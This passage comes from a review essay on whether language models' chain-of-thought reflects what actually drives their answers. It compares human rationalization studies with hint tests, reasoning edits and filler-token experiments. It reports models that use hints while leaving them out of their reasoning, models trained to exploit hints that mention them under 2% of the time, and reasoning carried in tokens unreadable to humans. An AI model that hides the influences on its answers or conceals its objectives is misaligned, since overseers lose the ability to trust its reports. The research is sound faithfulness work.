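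The category task was a version of the vehicle experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which explaining made people slower to learn exceptions. Each vehicle had a feature that predicted its category 80% of the time and a unique license plate. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to learn all ten vehicles when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. People in the original experiment explained each vehicle after learning the right answer, but Liu and colleagues had the models reason before guessing, so the reasoning could affect the guess itself.

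There are good signs that GPT-4o followed the general rule and ignored the exceptions when it used chain-of-thought. Its accuracy leveled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, which is the score that strategy would produce. When prompted to match license plates instead, it did as well with chain-of-thought as when answering directly. So the harm came from what the model reasoned about rather than from writing out reasoning in itself.

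Liu and colleagues explain the other three tasks by differences between people and models:

- **Contradictions.** The people in the original study had no training in logic, but models have met a great deal of it in their training data. GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest score without chain-of-thought, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
- **Tilted cups.** People do better when they imagine tilting the cups, and a model probably has no such sense of movement for words to interfere with. All the models scored between 31% and 42%, and with only 100 problems the test could easily have missed a small effect.
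- **Apartments.** People saw 48 facts for four seconds each and had to rely on memory. The models had about 320 facts in front of them throughout and could add up the pros and cons. When the best apartment was clearly better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

These explanations are sensible, and Liu and colleagues based them partly on what psychologists already knew about why people fail. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever causes the trouble in people.

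They also tested whether psychology had helped them find failures by comparing their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain-of-thought. None of 100,000 samples showed as large an average drop. The 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are less independent than this test assumes, but the human findings still seem to have been a useful guide.

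All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, but research from 2026 finds the same mixed pattern on other tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped models with questions about what people mean in social situations. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where models sometimes began with the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one.

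*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. This could be because they write more when a question is hard, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that some of the extra text did harm. The models also often worked backward from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. They did better when made to reason first and look for a matching option afterward.

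Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Researchers disagree about why it falls. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that accumulate at each step, and find that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limits on how much earlier text a model can attend to.

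The survey also reports that some models keep reasoning when told to answer directly, or even when given the correct answer. Researchers comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning therefore have to check that it stopped reasoning when told to.

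## Why can a sincere explanation be wrong about its cause?

People give wrong reasons even when they have nothing to hide, though the second-graders who used a shortcut and then described ordinary arithmetic may have been hiding something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe why they did something, so they work out a likely reason and sincerely report it as the real one.

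### Stockings, detergents and swinging cords

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, during a failed attempt to influence shoppers with smells. They suspect that people look from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

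In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". They were later asked for the first example that came to mind of various things, such as a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the average frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

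If the pairs made an answer twice as common, about half of the students who gave it would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could be the true reason. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced some students, but not which ones.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behavior by consulting a theory of what usually causes such behavior. On this account, their reports will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier fits this proposal. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third reported the hint even after persistent questioning. Some people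 had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played a part.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that sincere explanations can be wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary life.

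### What an outsider would guess

If people explain themselves by applying a common theory, an outsider who knows only the situation should give the same explanation. Bibb Latané and John Darley had already found something like this in their research on emergencies. A person who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room was less likely to help when more people overheard it too. Participants persistently said that the presence of others hadn't affected them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people, they also predicted that it would make no difference. The participants were no more accurate about this influence than people who had only heard about the situation.

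*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between participants' and observers' explanations is a confounded test of whether participants know their reasons directly. The paper is right that agreement proves little by itself. If someone drops a hot pan, an outsider will guess the reason correctly, but the person who dropped it may still know the reason directly. Agreement is stronger evidence against direct knowledge when both are wrong. Even then, participants and observers could share a motive for denying the truth. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may not want to believe that something trivial affects whether they help a person in distress.

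A better question is whether participants explain their own behavior more accurately than outsiders do. Ericsson and Simon accept that Nisbett and Wilson's participants did not, in a variety of settings. Other critics disagreed, objecting to the statistics in several of Nisbett's studies, and a reanalysis of one study found evidence that people did have access to their own reasons.

### Current thoughts and causes

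Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson asked the wrong kind of question. A shopper who never thought "this pair is on the right" has no memory of its position, so asking what caused the choice is a Level 3 request, which the shopper can answer only by inference. Asking what the shopper was thinking should produce fewer errors.

They also suggest how to tell a memory from a guess. Suppose an experimenter asks people whether they solved a problem by setting themselves subgoals. "Yes" is weak evidence of memory, because people could say it without remembering anything about the solution. If they immediately name particular subgoals that suit the problem and fit the other evidence, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remember those subgoals.

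This is a good defense of think-aloud recordings, but it concedes a lot, because someone can accurately report a step in their thinking and leave out what produced it. A shopper choosing stockings might say "this pair feels smoother". That could be an accurate record of a real impression that led to the choice, but a listener still wouldn't learn that rearranging the stockings would probably have changed the choice.

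### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The 1977 experiments couldn't show that any particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, this was a hidden copy of the one the participant had rejected, and the experimenter's sleeve covered the one they had chosen. The participant picked up the photograph and explained why they had chosen it.

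Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and the experimenters swapped the photographs on three of them. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we count people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but making the faces less alike had no effect. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

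Some people may have noticed but been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with the participants afterwards ruled this out. But the higher figure of 26% also comes from those interviews, so some people did speak up only when asked.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged both kinds equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some explanations mentioned features that only the new face had. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they had picked her for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. Other people described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Many explanations were too general to classify because they would have fitted either woman.

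People's ordinary explanations sound just like the false ones. On what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, this means people make up their ordinary explanations too. But the two kinds could also sound alike if people normally remember their reasons and guess, without realizing it, when the picture is wrong. The experiment can't settle which reading is right, but it does show that a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a false explanation from an ordinary one.

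In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no research program had done. They later found the same effect with food and drink as with faces. People detected no more than a third of the swapped samples overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

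### The hint test

Researchers look for similarly misleading explanations in models with a *hint test*, which works like the stocking study:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favors a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the cue as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain-of-thought acknowledges the cue.

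The result is an acknowledgment rate, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same place, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that option when it was wrong and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the arrangement.

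In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six types of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When the researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints, the models learned to use them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, from nine families. Across 498 questions and six types of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in more than 10,000 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, acknowledged the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of their cases.

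### The rate depends on the grader

Those figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain-of-thought *depended* on the hint. Young also graded the same cases another way. Software first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other models then voted on the cases without a match. The two methods often disagreed:

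| Type of hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
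| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Both methods could be working as intended. A chain might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. It would contain the right phrase, but a strict grader could decide that the argument doesn't rest on the opinion. This probably explains much of the large gap in the second row. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third method, the phrase search alone, which gives 74.4% overall.

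The relative rankings in Young's results change with the grader, although he says they stay stable. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under one grader and the highest under the other. Among the models, Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth, while Seed-1.6-Flash comes last under both graders.

Published estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 reveals what influenced its answer vary widely. Chen's team reported 39%, another team reported 59%, and Young's two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. The grader isn't the only reason for these differences, because Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's and the model may have changed between the studies. Nobody should quote any of these figures as the model's definitive rate.

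*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, and argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this. In a hint test, a model might switch to the hinted answer by chance, and a chain that doesn't mention the hint would then be accurate. Young used settings that reduce randomness, but asked each question without a hint only once.

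His results allow a rough estimate of this effect. The sixth type of hint, which merely reordered the options, produced only 186 switches to the target answer. If every hint came with that many accidental switches, they would make up 29% of the 650 switches in the table's first row but only 6% of the 3,232 in the "unauthorized" row. Part of the difference between those rows might therefore be unrelated to how open the models are.

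How often models acknowledge the hint also depends on where researchers look, because these models write their reasoning separately from the final response to the user. In a cruder count based on keywords, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their final responses 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a keyword count can't establish that, since a short final answer might leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a user who sees only the final response will usually not learn about the hint.

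All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites an earlier study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Rates based on misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to cases where the hint is useful.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues think these results show that a chain-of-thought can't serve as an explanation of a model without further checks. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimeters. If the prompt falsely states that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy that total into its reasoning without giving its source. A model might also calculate the longest side as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without noting the correction. Anyone following the written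 steps would get a different answer from the model's.

They worry partly because other researchers rely on models' written reasoning. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and found that 21.7% built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that this reasoning reflects the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A network does many things at once, so any readable account must leave some of them out. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the influenced answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then defended that reasoning with three kinds of evidence.

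The reasoning often mattered to the answer. Replacing it with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one. This is evidence that the reasoning drives some answers, but not that it is faithful.

They also sampled each answer many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% at 16 samples for Google's Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the rise as a sign that the shorter record was merely incomplete. But repeated sampling makes any occasional event look common. If a model mentions the hint in just 13% of its chains, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is:

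1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Zaman and Srivastava answer that the chance of a mention barely rose with more samples for two less conspicuous hints, whereas random mentions should have made it rise for all of them. But the chance would also stay nearly flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints. Also, by their own account, only 36% of the mentions their grader model reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. With that many false alarms, taking more samples will turn up more apparent mentions. They repeated some of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions, but they didn't repeat the sampling test this way.

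Their best evidence comes from separating direct and indirect effects, as Pearl does. Much as in *Thought Branches*, they took hint-influenced reasoning that didn't mention the hint and put it under the same question without the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely, and with the professor hint it did so for all three models on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence to the answer and wasn't merely a post-hoc rationalization.

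Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the written steps false. The shopper who found one pair of stockings smoother also left out a cause without saying anything false about the impression. But Zaman and Srivastava's best result should worry safety researchers as much as it reassures them, because the reasoning carries an influence that readers can't see.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain-of-thought to describe every internal computation, and they call some incomplete chains "lossy, not false". They consider unmentioned hints worse because the chain then presents a decision process that the model didn't use. That seems fair when the reasoning argues for an option on its merits, because a reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the professor's opinion.

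Barez and colleagues defend holding models to this standard even though people rationalize too. They argue that people's accounts in important matters can be checked against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers are free to inspect a model's activations in a way they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

### Do a model's explanations predict what it will do?

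Misleading explanations may give readers wrong expectations, which researchers can measure directly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. They predicted once without the explanation and once after reading it.

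The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% adds 9 of the 30 points available, so it scores 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Reading the chain-of-thought instead of the explanation led to the same conclusion.

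But any sensible explanation might help a reader make predictions, whatever its source. So Mayne and colleagues ran a version of the observer control, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Like an observer, the outside model had the question and the answer but no access to how the first model reached that answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with an outside model's |
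|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than outside explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and all five differences are statistically reliable. So these models had a small advantage over observers, of a kind that Nisbett and Wilson said people lack. The outside explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to anyone who saw the question and the answer.

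Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Some models could have drawn on their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models had the advantage too, and they don't write any reasoning before answering. The advantage may have a simpler cause, however. A model that learned to associate age with heart disease may rely on age when it answers and also name age when it explains, without using any record of how it answered. Its explanation would fit its behavior better than another model's explanation would, because the same training shaped both its explanation and its behavior. The result shows that the explanations contain information specific to the model, but not how that information got there.

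Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, and most on diagnosing diabetes, with 42.8%.

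Random variation explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions repeatedly and calculated the score a perfect predictor could reach. That score was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which actually scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 34.9%.

The test is also a limited measure of faithfulness. It mostly used yes-or-no questions about data tables, and the models had no obvious incentive to mislead. An explanation could also predict behavior well without describing the process behind it, just as an aching knee might predict rain without showing what causes it.

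Developers can train models to do better on tests like these. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains-of-thought that let another model predict the answer to an altered version of the question. When a chain failed, the model rewrote it, for example to say that a hint had influenced the answer, and the researchers trained it on the new version. On questions with hints, this training improved detection of a hint's influence by 35 points on a measure that also penalizes false alarms. On more general changes to the questions, predictions improved by only 2 points.

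The improvement also didn't carry over from hints that argued for an answer to hints that argued against one. If training had given the models a general ability to observe what influences them, this difference should have mattered less. They may have learned that certain kinds of hint tend to sway them, and to report that influence when such a hint appears. That would be a theory about their own behavior, like the theories Nisbett and Wilson attribute to people, but more accurate.

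## What happens to a model's answer when its reasoning is removed or altered?

A model's explanation can help readers predict what the model will do even if the explanation didn't cause its behavior. Researchers test whether written reasoning drives an answer by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The results vary widely by task, partly because some problems need written steps far more than others.

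### Why some problems need written steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems. Here is a simplified example. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. How many of these organs are there in each marsh?

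1. Ilea per manatee = 18
2. Manatees per marsh = 18 + 3 = 21
3. Glands per manatee = 21
4. Organs per manatee = 21 + 18 = 39
5. Organs per marsh = 21 × 39 = 819

(The real problems keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, which makes the answer 14.)

Each line depends on the one before it, so to answer in one run, a network would have to do all five calculations in order as information passes up through its layers. If it writes "21" instead, that number enters the next run at the bottom layer, and the network can use all its layers for the rest of the problem. Five calculations may well fit into one run, but a long enough chain would need more layers than the network has.

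Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, review and extend the theory of what written steps allow a network to compute. A network that writes no intermediate steps can solve only the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the problem gets. A network that writes out steps can work through any set of dependent calculations one at a time, as long as each is simple enough, and the number of steps it needs is proportional to the number of calculations. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, the network has the same limit as one that writes no steps.

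These results describe what a network with ideal weights could do as problems get larger, not what a trained model does with a particular problem. The claim that some problems exceed the limit also depends on standard but unproven conjectures.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several of the standard tests. A diagram in the paper illustrates some of them with the question "5! equals what?", and most of the examples below come from that diagram.

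| Change to the reasoning | Example | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The model answers at once | The model needed the text, or at least the extra tokens | It could answer without them |
| Cut it short | Keep only "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" | The missing sentences mattered | The model could do without them |
| Insert a mistake | "1x2x3x4x5 = 100" | The text drives the answer | The model ignored the mistake or repaired it |
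| Paraphrase it | "5! = 1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5" | The exact wording carried information | The ordinary meaning was probably enough |
| Resample one sentence | The model writes a different second sentence | That sentence mattered | It didn't, or later text made up for it |
| Replace it with filler | A row of dots | The content mattered | The length was enough, or the model needed neither |

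Lanham's team used all of these except resampling. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without any reasoning, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

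Written reasoning can also drive a model's answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, cutting the reasoning short changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra. Yet accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, so the reasoning must have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. This is good evidence that the model's choice of words didn't carry hidden information that helped it answer, but the finding may not apply to later models, which have much longer chains and different training.

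Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the models relied more on their reasoning when there were more numbers to add. Both results suggest that a model depends on written reasoning when it can't easily answer without it.

Resampling tests how a single sentence affects the answer. The experimenter deletes the sentence and everything after it, has the model continue many times, and compares the answers with those from runs that keep the sentence. If 70 of 100 runs reach the original answer with the sentence and 40 of 100 without it, the sentence raises the chance of that answer by 30 percentage points. Resampling is more natural than planting an error because the model writes all the text itself. But the model often replaces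 the deleted sentence with one that means the same thing, and the experimenter has to set those runs aside.

### Copying the last line

A chain of thought usually ends by stating the answer. If an experimenter alters an earlier step but leaves the last line in place, the model may copy the answer from that line. For a similar reason, Lanham's team paraphrased only the beginning of each chain, because paraphrasing the whole chain would have revealed the answer.

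*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a stated final answer can badly distort tests of which reasoning steps matter. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, the worked solutions that accompany a set of grade-school math problems and asked for the answers. These solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Errors in the first or middle third of a solution left accuracy at 97% or 98%, while errors in the last third cut it to 21%. When Garcia removed the final line, errors in the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

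He then varied the working and the final line separately. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer:

| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct working** | 100% | 40% |
| **Wrong working** | 95% | 2% |

The final line mattered much more than the working. When the final line was wrong, correct working still raised accuracy from 2% to 40%. Qwen3-8B showed almost the same pattern.

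Larger models seem less likely to follow a wrong final line in the reasoning. When the working was correct but the final line was wrong, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. However, size may not explain the whole difference, because Mistral was given a more forceful wrong ending than the two larger models. Qwen could also solve 30% of the problems from the question alone, compared with 5% for Mistral.

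These models were given someone else's finished solution, so they could use its answer without redoing the steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the steps are useless when a model writes them itself. When Garcia used solutions that never stated the answer, the early steps mattered most. Errors in those steps cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%.

When a model copies its answer from the text, the text still drives the answer, but the confound undermines any claim about which part of the reasoning is responsible. Garcia recommends testing whether the model can answer from the question alone, noting where the text states the answer, and corrupting each part of the text in turn. Experimenters can also delete everything after the error, including the original final line, and have the model continue from there.

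### Harder problems

Jia and Mu used that last design in the experiments described earlier, where Gemma-2-9B followed planted errors more often on harder tasks. In one type of edit, they did plant a wrong answer directly, such as "the answer is clearly (B)". But their other edits had broadly similar effects, so copying can't explain the overall pattern.

Their comparison had another weakness. They had changed numbers in the easy math problems and inserted false statements in the harder tasks, so the type of edit could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tried both types on both kinds of task:

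| Planted error | Grade-school math | Hard multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number | 3.9% followed it | 64.5% followed it |
| A false statement | 6.5% followed it | 18.6% followed it |

Difficulty mattered for both types of error, but on the hard arithmetic the type of error also mattered a great deal, presumably because a wrong number is used in the next calculation. To test whether the reasoning drives the answer, an edit has to change something that the task uses.

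The pattern also appears within one set of general-knowledge questions with the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the subject "global facts". This is better evidence than the comparison between sets, because some of the labels were unreliable. When people checked a random sample, they found that Gemma followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for general knowledge and zero for grade-school math. The order of the three sets stays the same, but the 40.9% originally reported for hard reasoning is probably too high.

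Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of the time), as the theory predicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was also less accurate than Gemma on all three, but it followed only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of errors.

Jia and Mu think the model learned to check its steps from its training in long reasoning. That is plausible, although they kept only its longer chains, which may have affected the rates. If they are right, planting an error is a weaker test of today's leading models, which have had much more training of this kind. A model that checks its work may reject a planted error even if its answer depends heavily on its written steps.

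Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, studied how planted errors affect a model's internal activations. Qwen 3-4B judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful, while the researchers tracked its activations along a direction that distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. Flawed reasoning shifted these activations for many steps in "hard" cases but only briefly in "easy" ones. However, the researchers had defined hard cases as those where flawed reasoning damaged the model's judgments, so we should expect some lasting internal change. The result is more useful as a description of how an error spreads than as separate evidence that difficulty matters.

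### Edits with a predicted answer

A model's answer can change even if the model didn't use the altered step, because the edit might just have disrupted its output. A stricter test is to predict which new answer the altered step should lead to, then check whether the model gives it.

Suppose a prompt contains these facts: Mib's friend is Tork, Tork's friend is Zan, and Pell's friend is Rue. The model has to name the friend of Mib's friend. It writes "Step 1: Tork" and would go on to answer Zan. An experimenter changes "Tork" to "Pell" in that step and has the model continue. If the model uses the written step, it should now answer Rue, which a model merely confused by the change would be unlikely to do.

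In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) built 250 problems like this from made-up words, each with two to six lookups. When they edited a step written by Qwen3-4B, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. This is strong evidence that written steps can drive an answer.

They also changed the activations without changing the text. They took the activations for the alternative name from another run and inserted them at one layer, at the position where the model had written the original name. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activations at a random position.

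Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how much a model uses its stated steps. But the lower figure could instead be due to a weakness in their second method. It leaves the original name in the text and in all the layers below the altered one, where later tokens can still attend to it. The method succeeded only 83% of the time even when they applied it to the underlying fact in the prompt. The true figure may therefore be closer to 88% than to 77%.

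In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, changing the activations produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups and 29.7% with six. This fall might partly reflect the model's own errors, because reaching the predicted answer also requires doing all the remaining lookups correctly, and a weak model is more likely to get one wrong when there are more of them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models rely more on their text when a task is hard.

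### Do the words matter, or only the extra tokens?

Written reasoning might also help just by being long. Researchers test this with filler, usually rows of dots or counting sequences, which serves the same purpose as the meaningless hand movements in the gesture experiments.

Each dot gives the network another set of activations to use. But all the dots pass through the same layers, and a dot doesn't carry a result back to the bottom layer as a written "21" does. Filler can therefore make room for parallel calculations, but it can't extend a chain of calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

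Filler did not help early language models. Lanham's team found that it did not raise accuracy on any of their eight question sets, although real reasoning had raised accuracy by 15 points on the algebra problems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) also reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly, but warns against assuming the same of larger models.

The warning was justified. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, describe work by Greenblatt in which a count to 300 nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require three linked facts, from 18% to 34%. They found similar gains in two large open-weight models, neither of which had special training in the use of filler:

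| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a short system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, and the activations at the dots mattered. Both findings count against the idea that filler helps by changing the prompt's format in some way that suits the model.

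Brauer and colleagues transplanted the activations at the dots from one question into a run on another. The two questions asked the model to add the same number to different facts. After the transplant, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. So the activations at the dots held information about a particular question, and the model used some of it.

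They also compared how DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with dots and with written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order as when the model answered at once, from lower layers to higher ones. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory well. Filler spreads an ordinary single run over more tokens, while writing breaks the problem into several runs.

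Training can make models better at using empty tokens. According to Brauer and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues found that adding a special "pause" token improved results on many tests when it was used from the start of training, but gave mixed results when it was introduced only in fine-tuning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) goes further by training a model to reason in tokens that mean nothing to a human reader.

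Filler can help smaller models too, though the evidence is weaker. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on knowledge and science questions. The best kind and amount of filler differed between models, so some of the largest gains may have come from trying many combinations and picking the best one.

Extra tokens alone can therefore help some models, especially on short problems. This makes the dots test harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer when dots replace its reasoning may be using the dots to compute it. Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots, which leaves much less room for this extra computation.

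### Training on the wrong reasoning

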